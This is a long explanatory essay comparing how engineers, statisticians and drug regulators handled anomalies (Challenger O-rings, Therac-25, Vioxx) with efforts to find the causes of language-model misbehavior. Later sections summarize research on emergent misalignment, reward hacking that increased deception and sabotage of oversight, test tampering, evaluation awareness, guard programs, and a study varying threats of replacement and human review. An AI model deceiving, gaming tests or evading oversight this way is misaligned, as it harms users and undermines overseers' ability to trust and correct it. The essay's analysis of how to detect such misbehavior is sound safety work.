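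Physical theory did give people a way to discard bad explanations. If a heating pad had caused the burns at Yakima, it would have matched them, and it did not. An electric shock at Tyler would have required an electrical fault, and there was none. People rejected both explanations as soon as they checked them. The bladder effect implied just as clearly that the pressure would not return once the crew had let it out. The pressure did return, in front of a room full of people, but nobody there treated this as a test of the explanation. They kept believing it because it sounded physical and came from an experienced man.

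Physics also gave people reasons to be confident. "Five orders of magnitude", "within limits" and "fail-safe" were all engineering claims, and each one made a sign of danger easier to accept. The Yakima staff had a burned patient and no other good explanation, but they trusted the claimed improvement of five orders of magnitude, which gave them more reason to rule the machine out. An engineering theory can therefore lead people to accept an anomaly sooner, even when the theory is false or applies to the wrong part of the machine.

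Accident reports make interpretation seem to fail more often than it does, because they record the anomalies that people got wrong. The day before the blowout, the same rig had trouble with a valve device in the well, and BP's people did call the shore for advice. Borger traced his blown fuses to the software, and no one was hurt. Engineers presumably make correct diagnoses like his all the time, and hardly any of them lead to an official inquiry.

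The cases show that known failure physics is not enough to keep people from accepting a dangerous anomaly, though they do not show how often it does prevent this. They also show that investigators with a year to work may establish far more than a crew can in an evening. A fair comparison with language models has to start from what the people on the rig, in the hangar and at the hospital could find out before they had to decide.

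## What does a run of successes prove?

People deciding what to do about an anomaly usually have a history to look at. The machine has run for years without disaster, perhaps with the same fault. What that history proves depends on what else they know. An engineer who knows how fast a crack grows can work out how long a cracked part will last. A statistician who knows the conditions in which damage occurred, but not its full cause, can work out which conditions are more dangerous. People who know only that the machine has succeeded many times can still put an upper limit on its failure rate, though that limit is often too high to be reassuring.

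### Living with a crack

NASA defended its cracked turbine blades by arguing that a crack takes time to grow. For many metals, engineers can calculate how much time. They use the Paris law, which the engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues developed in the early 1960s:

$$\frac{da}{dN} = C\,(\Delta K)^m, \qquad \Delta K = Y\,\Delta\sigma\sqrt{\pi a}$$

Here $a$ is the length of the crack and $N$ counts the loading cycles, such as the pressurizations of an aircraft cabin. $\Delta K$ measures how severely each cycle strains the metal at the crack's tip. It rises with the stress range $\Delta\sigma$ and the length of the crack. $Y$ corrects for the shape of the part. Engineers find $C$ and $m$ by growing cracks in samples of the metal.

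Suppose that $C = 10^{-11}$ (with lengths in meters and stresses in megapascals), $m = 3$ and $Y = 1$, which are plausible values for steel. Each cycle changes the stress by 100 megapascals, and the part will break when a crack that is now 1 millimeter long reaches 25. Adding up the growth gives

$$N = \frac{2}{C\,(\Delta\sigma\sqrt{\pi})^3}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.001}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{0.025}}\right) \approx 909{,}000 \text{ cycles}$$

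The crack takes about 568,000 of those cycles to reach 4 millimeters and only 341,000 more to reach 25. If inspectors can reliably find a 4-millimeter crack and look every 100,000 cycles, they will have three chances to catch it. They can leave the small crack in service without lowering their standard, because the standard already allows for it.

The calculation also shows that tolerating the crack would be unsafe if the stress doubled. The crack would grow eight times as fast, and the part would last about 114,000 cycles. The crack would go from 4 millimeters to 25 in about 43,000 cycles, less than half the interval between inspections, so it could break the part before anyone looked. An engineer knows this beforehand and can monitor the stress.

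After 800,000 cycles without a failure, the crack is about 11 millimeters long and the part has only 109,000 cycles left. An engineer who measured the crack would order a new part, but someone who only counted successes would have grown more confident with each cycle.

Samples of metal vary, so engineers also divide the calculated life by a safety factor. And the law has to fit the part, but the designers' theory of tearing did not fit what happened on Aloha 243.

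### Cold joints

Nobody had a formula like this for the shuttle's O-rings, but NASA had records of the temperature at each launch and the damage that followed. Simonoff (1999) lists both for 23 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last; the boosters from the other flight sank. Joint temperatures ranged from 53°F to 81°F. All four flights below 65°F came back with damaged O-rings in the joints between booster segments, but only three of the nineteen warmer flights did.

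On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers discussed the cold forecast by telephone for three hours. A teaching handout from the University of Waterloo uses that discussion to show what can happen when people judge a trend from part of the data. The participants looked mainly at the seven flights with damage, which took place at 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. Simonoff notes that nobody drew a plot that included the undamaged flights. The pattern appears only when those flights are included, because nearly all the warm flights were undamaged and all the cold ones had damage.

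After the accident, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley analyzed the risk in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), using only data from before it. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic failure of these joints was at least 13 percent at 31°F and would have been at least 2 percent at 60°F.

A committee that reviewed NASA's risk methods worked through a similar calculation in National Academies Press' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*. It fitted this equation to the flight record:

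$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 7.8 - 0.17\,t + 0.0024\,s$$

where $p$ is the chance that gas erodes the first ring in a given joint, $t$ is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and $s$ is the pressure of the leak test in pounds per square inch. At 31°F and the usual 200 pounds, $p$ is about 0.95. But no flight had been colder than 53°F, and the 90 percent confidence interval for that estimate runs from 0.5 to 1.

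The committee found no statistically significant effect of leak-test pressure. It called this "curious" because engineers had blamed the test for the erosion. The engineers may still have been right about the holes in the putty, since a real effect could easily go undetected in 23 flights. But anyone who had acted on their partial explanation would have changed the leak test and still launched in the cold.

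Erosion of one ring does not destroy a shuttle, so the committee multiplied the chance of erosion by the chances of the steps that had to follow. Gas had got past an eroded ring in 7 of 24 cases, and in 2 of those 7 it had eroded the second ring. The committee also needed the chance that an eroded second ring would fail, but no second ring had ever failed. If that chance was one in four, the 90 percent interval for the chance of losing at least one joint on the mission ran from 1 to about 12 percent. The committee offered this calculation only as an illustration of method.

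These estimates are too vague to certify anything, but they would have been good enough to decide whether to launch that morning or wait for warmer weather. Dalal and his colleagues had the advantage of knowing which variable to study. Before the accident, an analyst might have picked the putty or the leak test instead, although engineers had suspected the cold since January 1985. People can collect this kind of evidence without fully understanding the mechanism, and researchers do something comparable when they vary a language model's situation and count how often it misbehaves.

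### Successes and nothing else

Now suppose people know only that a system has run $n$ times without failing. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ succeed is $(1-p)^n$. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used the other side of this sum, $1-(1-p)^n$, for the chance of at least one failure. A clean record is unlikely if $p$ is large, so it allows people to reject large values of $p$. By convention, statisticians reject any value that would have produced such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that survives is

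$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

After 24 shuttle flights without a loss, $p_{\max}$ is 11.7 percent. At that loss rate, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen one time in twenty. Feynman reported that some NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. To support that figure with successes alone, NASA would have had to fly about 300,000 times without a loss.

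The same formula applies to AI agents. If an agent completes a million runs without misbehaving, its rate of misbehavior is probably no higher than 3 in a million. If customers then run it ten million times a day, it could still fail 30 times a day at that rate. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the failures are, since the formula counts a badly named file the same as a break-in at another company.

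The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked instead what a person with no prior opinion should expect. After a time $t_0$ without failure, the chance of getting through a further time $t$ is

$$P(\text{no failure}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If $t$ equals $t_0$, the answer is one half. By this reasoning, someone who had seen 24 safe flights and knew nothing else should have expected a 4 percent chance of disaster on the next flight and a 50 percent chance over the next 24.

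An observer who began with a good reason to trust the system would expect better. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that testing adds little to such trust when the target is high. A person who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million must more or less have believed it already. They add that a belief this strong needs a scientific basis. The Paris law can provide one for a crack in steel, and Thiokol's erosion formula seemed to provide one for the O-rings, but developers of language models have nothing equivalent.

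What a run of successes proves also depends on what people count as a success. The shuttle had 24 successes in 24 flights if a success means that the crew came home. Under the original standard, which was that gas should not damage the rings, the joints between segments had 16 successes in 23. When NASA accepted erosion, it in effect reclassified flights with erosion from failures to successes, so its run of successes got longer although the joint had not improved. A company that stops counting some kind of shortcut as misbehavior will improve its agent's record in the same way.

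### When the count no longer applies

The formula includes one factor of $1-p$ for each run, which is valid only if the runs are independent and $p$ is the same for every run.

Runs that closely resemble one another are not independent. Suppose the million agent runs covered only 1,000 kinds of task, and the agent always behaved the same way on tasks of one kind. The developer would then have only 1,000 independent observations. The upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 3 in a million to 3 in a thousand, which allows up to 30,000 failures a day at ten million runs a day. Real agents vary somewhat even on identical tasks, so the correct limit lies between those two rates, but readers can't tell where if the developer reports only the number of runs.

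Retraining changes $p$, and developers often retrain a model because it has misbehaved. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty with ordinary software. A programmer who corrects one error may introduce another, and there is no limit to how much worse the new one could be. The only way they see to gain confidence in a correction is to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure. For a retrained model, $n$ therefore goes back to zero. The old record should arguably count for something, since the new model may be very like the old one, but Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, and without one nobody can say how much of the record to carry over.

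Even when every correction works, the returns diminish. In the testing of one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Programmers tend to find the errors that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining errors rarely cause failures and removing each one helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the errors each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. If 10,000 copies ran at once, one such error would cause a failure about every six months.

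New users or new tasks can change $p$ even if the program stays the same, as happened whenever a new class of students started using the Therac-20 and blew its fuses. Littlewood and Strigini said that a program's reliability in one setting could not be calculated from tests in another. When a company gives an agent a new tool or lets it run for days instead of minutes, the company's long record of the agent's performance may be for a job the agent no longer does.

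### Software has no heavier load

Engineers get around this problem with many physical structures by testing them under a heavier load than they will ever carry. A bridge that holds 100 tons will almost certainly hold 50, so one severe test covers many milder cases.

The computer scientist David Parnas explained why software doesn't allow this when he resigned from a US government panel on missile defense. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) argues that in the systems older branches of engineering deal with, small changes in input produce small changes in output, so a system within its normal range contains "no hidden surprises". Software has an enormous number of separate states, and no continuous function connects them. On the Therac-25, the same correction could be harmless or fatal depending on how fast the operator typed it. Typing speed is easy to measure,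 but nobody had reason to think of it as a kind of load. Littlewood and Strigini likewise observe that software fails because of an unexpected combination of events, and that there is usually no single stress a tester could increase.

Parnas separates physical systems from software too sharply. A steel column under a growing weight stays almost straight and then buckles, and an O-ring that has sealed well at one temperature may not seal at a lower one. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* also argues that continuity is a useful idea even for software. Still, engineers often know roughly where to look for surprises in physical systems.

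Language models fit neither description neatly. Much of the arithmetic inside a model is smooth, but its input and output are separate fragments of text. Changing one fragment early in a task can lead an agent to open a different file or run a different command, and its later choices depend on what it finds. It is also unclear what would count as a heavier load for a model. An agent that behaves well on a hard programming task may misbehave on an easy one that offers a tempting shortcut.

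### How much testing would be enough?

Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement for flight software, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a program would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies until one failed would take 114 years. One failure would not be enough to estimate the rate precisely.

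Testing can show that a system meets a more modest target. *Stopping rules for operational testing of safety-critical software* describes software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The required failure rate was one in 1,000 demands, and the power company volunteered to demonstrate this statistically. By the formula above, about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure would be enough.

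Computers have also become much faster, and when Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they acknowledged that engineers could now simulate very long periods of use. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. But as simulated testing increases, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the checking program catches every failure.

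A developer may be able to run an agent through a million tests, so for AI these other doubts matter a great deal. If the checking program misses half of all misbehavior at random, the upper limit doubles to 6 in a million, which is a small correction. But clean runs provide no evidence about a kind of misbehavior that the program always misses, however many runs there are. More test runs also won't show how a model behaves elsewhere if it recognizes tests and behaves differently in them.

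Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), two specialists in the safety of critical systems, applied this tradition to AI in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Because a learned model's workings are hard to understand in detail, they wrote, evaluators have to treat it as a black box, for example by trying it on random inputs or employing people to provoke it into misbehaving. In their view, these methods give very low confidence, and more effort of the same kind will not produce the confidence that a critical system needs. Evaluators lack a theory that would connect the behavior they measure to the behavior they care about after release.

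Nobody could have demonstrated before modern aircraft flew that their software would fail only once in a billion hours, yet Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving these aircraft has come from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. Where software has contributed to crashes, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, they blame the requirements themselves. So people can build very reliable software without being able to prove its reliability beforehand. But reviewers can work out what each instruction in an aircraft program does, which nobody can do with a language model.

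Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend relying less on the model. A simpler program, which they call a guard, would watch what the model does and stop it from leaving a safe range. Engineers can test and analyze a small guard far more thoroughly than a model. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this approach to monitoring a nuclear reactor through a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow, without tracking everything in the core. They liken it to "the fox guarding the henhouse" when companies respond to misbehavior only by adjusting the model, and they are scornful of companies that do this.

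A guard works only where someone can state in advance what the model must not do, in terms that a simple program can check. For example, a guard can block an agent's attempts to connect to the internet, although it may miss some of them. Guarding against an agent that misreports its results is much harder, because checking the report may take as much skill as doing the work.

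## How does medicine treat harmful signals whose mechanism is disputed?

Investigators eventually settled the cause of most of the engineering anomalies, so this section turns to medicine to see what people do while experts still disagree about a cause. Regulators approve a drug when controlled trials show that its benefits outweigh its harms, even if no one fully understands how it works. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971.

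Aspirin and similar painkillers block an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, which has two forms. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining and makes blood platelets clump together, while COX-2 causes pain and inflammation. Older painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen block both forms, so they can also cause ulcers and bleeding. Merck developed rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, to block only COX-2 and spare the stomach. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999.

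### Twenty heart attacks against four

*Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reports the VIGOR trial, which tested whether rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than naproxen. The researchers gave rofecoxib to 4,047 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and naproxen to 4,029. The rofecoxib dose was twice the maximum approved for long-term use. Over a median of nine months, rofecoxib patients had 2.1 ulcers, bleeds or similar events per 100 patient-years, against 4.5 for naproxen patients. (A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.) But 0.4 percent of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen group.

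In *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), the journal's editors disclosed that the paper had left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group, and that at least two of its authors had known about them more than four months before publication. Including them brings the totals to 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, a ratio of 5 instead of 4.25. The omission also made the danger look limited to fewer patients than it was. The paper had reported no significant difference among patients whose medical history did not call for aspirin, and all three missing heart attacks were among those patients.

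VIGOR compared rofecoxib with naproxen and had no placebo group. *COX-2 Inhibitors* (Drazen, 2005) explains that this left three possibilities: rofecoxib caused heart attacks, naproxen prevented them, or the difference was chance. Chance is a poor explanation, because if the two drugs had carried equal risk, 20 or more of the 24 heart attacks would have occurred in the rofecoxib group in only about one in 1,300 such trials. The trial could not distinguish between the other two.

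The same biochemistry supported both explanations. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which promotes clots, while COX-2 is the main source of prostacyclin, which opposes them. Naproxen might prevent heart attacks, as aspirin does, because it reduces thromboxane, and rofecoxib might cause them because it reduces prostacyclin without reducing thromboxane.

### Merck's defense

According to the consumer guide Worst Pills, Best Pills, Merck told an FDA advisory committee in February 2001 that naproxen's protective effect accounted for the whole difference, which would mean Merck's own drug had caused none of it. The FDA's reviewer could not dismiss this explanation but found several lines of evidence against the claim that it was the only cause.

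Merck had better grounds for its explanation than the rig crew had for the bladder effect. VIGOR's designers had anticipated that older painkillers might prevent some clots, and had arranged for independent committees to check cardiovascular events. Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005) reports that in 1998 the company gave the FDA the data that had raised the worry about prostacyclin. In eight earlier trials with about 5,400 patients, clotting events were about as common with rofecoxib as with other painkillers. When the VIGOR results arrived in March 2000, Merck checked two continuing trials in elderly people with early Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment and found no excess over placebo.

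The difficulty was the size of the effect. If rofecoxib did nothing to the heart and naproxen prevented a fraction $e$ of heart attacks, the ratio between the groups would be

$$\frac{1}{1-e} = 5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 0.8$$

To explain VIGOR's result by itself, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks. Even at 1.68, the bottom of the 95 percent confidence interval for VIGOR's ratio, the figure would be 40 percent. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, an analysis published in The Lancet in 2004, put naproxen's effect in observational studies at about 14 percent. People may take naproxen less regularly in ordinary life than in a trial, so its effect in a trial could be larger, but it would have to be nearly three times as large to reach even 40 percent.

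The Lancet analysis also combined the randomized trials available by the end of 2000 and found 2.3 times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib as on the comparison treatments. It concluded that rofecoxib should have come off the market several years earlier. Yet a pooled analysis of more than 28,000 patients in 23 trials from Merck's program had found no significant excess of cardiovascular events on rofecoxib compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen.

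The two analyses disagree partly because Merck kept comparisons with naproxen separate, while the Lancet researchers combined all the controls because they saw little evidence that the choice of control mattered. With only 52 heart attacks across three kinds of control, they could have missed a real difference. Merck's analysis covered a little over 14,000 patient-years, but only about six months per patient, so it was unlikely to reveal a harm that took longer to develop.

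VIGOR had no placebo group, so Mukherjee (2001) compared its heart attack rates with those in the placebo groups of four aspirin trials. But VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, while the people in the aspirin trials were mostly healthy volunteers, so a difference in rates might have been due to differences between these groups rather than the drug.

### A placebo group, in a trial about something else

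Merck drafted a protocol in 2002 for a study of cardiovascular outcomes, but Drazen notes that nobody started a randomized trial aimed mainly at heart risk. The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a Merck-funded trial testing whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps. Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, wrote that the harm came to light "only by happenstance". That is a little unfair, since APPROVe's plan included monitoring cardiovascular events, although heart risk was not the reason for the trial.

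*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports results for 1,287 patients on the normal dose of rofecoxib and 1,299 on placebo. An outside committee that did not know who had taken rofecoxib confirmed each heart attack, stroke or other clotting event.

| Months of treatment | Events on rofecoxib (per 100 patient-years) | Events on placebo (per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk |
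|---|---|---|---|
| 0–18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 |
| 19–36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 |
| Whole trial | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the overall relative risk ran from 1.19 to 3.11. The trial ended on 30 September 2004, about two months early, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib from the market the same day.

These figures don't reliably show that rofecoxib was safe for 18 months and then became dangerous.

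The rate on rofecoxib rose only modestly in the second half. Most of the change in the ratio came from the placebo group, whose rate fell by two-thirds, and chance probably played some part in a fall that large. The investigators also made this comparison after seeing the data.

*Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* (Mayor, 2005) reports an estimate that the drug could have caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. The estimate appeared in a study of patients at a California healthcare organization, about 27,000 of whom had taken rofecoxib.

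### Did the dispute make the warning easier to discount?

The dispute over mechanism probably helped Merck defend Vioxx. Merck could accept every number in the VIGOR trial and still deny that its drug was harmful by arguing that naproxen, the comparison drug, had protected patients. That position would have been much harder to defend if biologists had agreed in 2000 that suppressing prostacyclin causes heart attacks. But Merck might have been worse off with no theory at all, because without the biochemistry of platelets, its claim about naproxen would have sounded like a guess.

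Other influences would have remained even if scientists had agreed on the mechanism. Yearly sales of rofecoxib and similar drugs exceeded $5 billion before the withdrawal, and the paper would still have omitted three heart attacks.

Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 without an agreed mechanism for the harm, and still called the mechanism "uncertain" when it explained the withdrawal to the FDA. The following April, two senior FDA officials, Jenkins and Seligman (2005), doubted in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* that selectively blocking COX-2 caused the harm. If it did, low-dose aspirin should have cancelled the extra risk, but in several studies it had not. Some selective drugs also looked no worse for the heart than the older painkillers ibuprofen and diclofenac. Jenkins and Seligman acknowledged that the Alzheimer's trials had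 not reproduced APPROVe's result.

The officials nevertheless recommended a prominent warning on every prescription painkiller of this broad type, including the older ones. They wrote that the agency could not wait years for definitive data, and proposed treating the risk as common to the whole class until long-term trials showed otherwise. After VIGOR, by contrast, rofecoxib had stayed on sale while its critics tried to prove that it was harmful. The mechanism was disputed both times, but the officials now had placebo-controlled evidence, and they shifted the burden of proof to anyone claiming that a drug in the class did not carry the risk.

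### Stopping rules

An outside safety board periodically reviewed APPROVe's data, but Bresalier and colleagues state that the trial had no formal stopping rule. Before a trial begins, such a rule sets how large a difference between the groups will end it.

Suppose a trial has two equal groups, and its rule is to stop if at least 15 of the first 20 heart attacks occur among patients on the drug. If the drug has no effect on the heart, each heart attack is equally likely to occur in either group, and the chance of a false alarm is

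$$P = \frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k} \approx 0.02$$

The rule will stop the trial about 90 percent of the time if the drug multiplies the risk by five, but only about 30 percent of the time if the drug doubles it. The people writing the rule can see this weakness in advance, without a theory of how the drug might cause heart attacks, and can choose a lower threshold or wait for more events.

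Writing the rule first also prevents people from deciding what a result means after they have seen it, as the crew at Macondo did with 1,400 psi. It controls false alarms from repeated checks, too. If researchers check a harmless drug at five evenly spaced points and stop the trial whenever the difference passes the usual 5 percent test, they will stop wrongly about 14 percent of the time. Statisticians therefore require stronger evidence at each check.

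A stopping rule detects a difference between groups but doesn't identify the cause. Having 20 of the 24 heart attacks in one group would have triggered the rule above, but Merck could still have attributed the difference to a protective effect of naproxen. A rule also might not have ended APPROVe much sooner, because the groups had similar numbers of events during the first 18 months of treatment. People can also override a rule, as NASA did when it repeatedly waived its launch constraint.

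### Counting reports

Trials are usually too small to reveal rare harms, so regulators also collect reports from doctors and patients who suspect that a drug has hurt someone. These reports do not say how many people took the drug safely, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them alone. The proportional reporting ratio instead compares the share of reports that mention a particular harm. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 100 of 50,000 reports about all other drugs:

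$$\text{PRR} = \frac{20/1{,}000}{100/50{,}000} = \frac{0.02}{0.002} = 10$$

Liver failure makes up ten times as large a share of the reports for this drug as for the others. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the drug multiplies the risk of liver failure by ten, or that it causes liver failure at all. Doctors may prescribe it to people whose livers are already failing. A news story may have prompted doctors to report cases they otherwise wouldn't have. The ratio also depends on the number of unrelated complaints. If another 3,000 patients report nausea, the 20 liver reports fall from 2 percent of the total to 0.5 percent and the ratio drops to 2.5, although the drug is no safer.

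The method works badly for common illnesses. Drazen points out that a cluster of liver failure reports stands out because liver failure is rare, while heart attacks and strokes are common. At the rates in APPROVe, a doctor with 100 patients on rofecoxib for a year would have seen one or two clotting events, compared with about one on placebo, a difference too small for any doctor to notice. For this reason, Jenkins and Seligman refused to treat the long marketing history of older painkillers as evidence that the drugs were safe for the heart.

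Regulators could calculate the same ratio for AI agents, for example by comparing agents by the share of their incident reports that involve deleted files. It would have the same flaws. Users would report dramatic failures more readily than small errors in a spreadsheet, and misbehavior common to every agent would not stand out in any one agent's reports.

### What AI developers can borrow

Controlled comparison also works well for AI agents. Developers can run two versions on the same tasks thousands of times and count how often each misbehaves. But the wrong comparison can leave the cause unclear, as it did in VIGOR. Suppose a new agent tampers with its tests four times as often as the agent it replaces. The latest training may have caused the tampering, or the old agent may have had a safeguard that the new one lacks. Testing a version of the new agent without the latest training would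 help separate these explanations, as a placebo group would have in VIGOR.

Before a training run starts, a company can also decide how much misbehavior of each kind will make it pause the run, and have people who do not report to the team in charge do the counting. As with the heart attack rule, it can calculate beforehand how often these thresholds would miss a real problem.

Medicine's practice of accumulating evidence over years applies less well to AI. A rofecoxib tablet contained the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, so researchers could combine five years of trials. Developers often retrain and replace AI models, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. For the same reason, a run of successes loses its value as evidence after retraining.

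A drug also acts the same way inside a trial and outside it. Patients and doctors do react to being tested, so VIGOR and APPROVe hid from them who was taking which tablet. A language model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Its developers would have to hide the test from the model itself, and may have no reliable way to check whether they succeeded.

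## How far can the causes of language-model misbehavior be found?

AI researchers can come close to rerunning the same case with one thing changed. This was impossible in the VIGOR trial, because a patient who took rofecoxib for nine months could not repeat those months on naproxen. Researchers can train two copies of a model on examples that differ in one respect, put a model in the same situation thousands of times with a single sentence changed, or alter the activity inside a model while it runs. No agreed theory explains why language models misbehave in general, but these methods have produced causal accounts of particular misbehavior, and some have better support than the shuttle engineers' account of the holes in the putty.

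One act can have several causes at once. When an agent tampers with the tests meant to check its work, earlier training may have rewarded tampering, the task may have been impossible to finish honestly, and a pattern of activity inside the model linked to cheating may have been unusually strong. A researcher who finds a cause in the training therefore has not ruled out one in the situation.

### Six thousand examples of bad code

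Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad conduct. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues found it by accident. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request, such as one for a function that copies a file, with code that contained a security flaw. None of the examples mentioned the flaws.

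The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. The researchers looked further because it rated its own alignment with human values at 40 out of 100. It refused to give them a napalm recipe, so a tester who stopped there would have passed it. But in response to harmless questions, it wrote that AIs should rule the world and suggested antifreeze muffins to a user who was tired of her husband. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a selected group of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger group, while ordinary GPT-4o almost never did.

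A 5.9 percent rate of bad answers is easy to miss. If each answer carried that risk independently, someone who read ten answers would have a 54 percent chance of seeing no bad ones, and would need to read about 50 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

The comparison models make this a causal account. According to The Decoder, a model trained on the same requests but with secure code showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code after the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for it for teaching purposes. The insecure code therefore can't have been the whole cause. Misalignment appeared only when the model learned to give insecure code, without warning, to users who had not asked for it.

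Even so, Betley's group could not have predicted how bad the misbehavior would be. After the same training, GPT-3.5 Turbo misbehaved less than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini didn't misbehave at all unless the researchers asked it to answer in code. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and those models gave malicious answers 40 percent of the time. Nobody had a formula that could predict that rate from the 5.9 percent figure. "We don't think we have a full explanation of why this happens," Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine.

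### From bad advice to reward hacking

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with advice as well as code. They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate versions of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned after training on any set of wrong answers, but not after training on correct ones. For example, when asked for ways to make money fast, a version trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

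Fine-tuning can make a language model misaligned even when the model has no safety training to lose. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It was fairly well behaved beforehand, with a misalignment score of 7 percent, but afterwards it was about as misaligned as the ordinary version. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training, but that explanation, at least in its simple form, can't account for this result.

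A language model told to be wrong had written all the bad advice, so the new model might also have absorbed an attitude carried in that text. Wang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. This gave the model no other model's writing to copy, and a score contains far less information than a page of text. The model still became misaligned in many of the subjects. The researchers took this to mean that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it.

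Reward hacking is the case that matters most in practice, because developers can easily reward shortcuts by accident, whereas they don't knowingly train their products on bad advice. The evidence on whether it leads to broad misalignment is mixed. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to hack real coding tasks, it did not become broadly misaligned, but it did deceive and sabotage oversight more. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists reward hacks among the kinds of training data that have reproduced broad misalignment, and cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. How far the misalignment spreads seems to depend on training details that nobody can yet specify beforehand.

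The teaching experiment suggests that if developers stated in the training text that a shortcut was allowed, a model might learn the shortcut without also learning to deceive. Developers can derive that prediction from a causal account and test it, even though they lack a full theory.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites an objection by Minder and colleagues, who argue that fine-tuning on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and that researchers should mix in harmless data. Some of the OpenAI results support them. When Wang and colleagues mixed right answers with wrong ones, the outcome depended on the proportion of wrong ones. Data written by humans caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A developer who wants to explain misbehavior in a finished product has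 a harder job than Betley did, because the training data runs to trillions of words, many further stages follow, and retraining a large model without each suspect ingredient would take far too long.

### Twelve things about a situation

Changing a model's situation takes far fewer resources than changing its training. For *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built eleven simulated settings in which a model could do something its users would not want. In one, an assistant picks out important workplace messages for a chief executive, and one of the messages recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a model reviews the work of copies of itself for reward hacking.

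The researchers varied twelve features of these settings independently. They called six of them strategic, because those six should matter to a system that is pursuing a goal:

- whether the instructions give the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether someone plans to replace or restrict the model
- whether a human will review its actions
- whether the unwanted act would achieve anything
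- whether the model's reasoning is private

The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behavior, instructions to work independently, the amount of irrelevant text and the calendar date. The researchers ran 23 models through 628,653 trials, having registered their questions and analysis in advance, and fitted this equation:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{\,b + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{12}}$$

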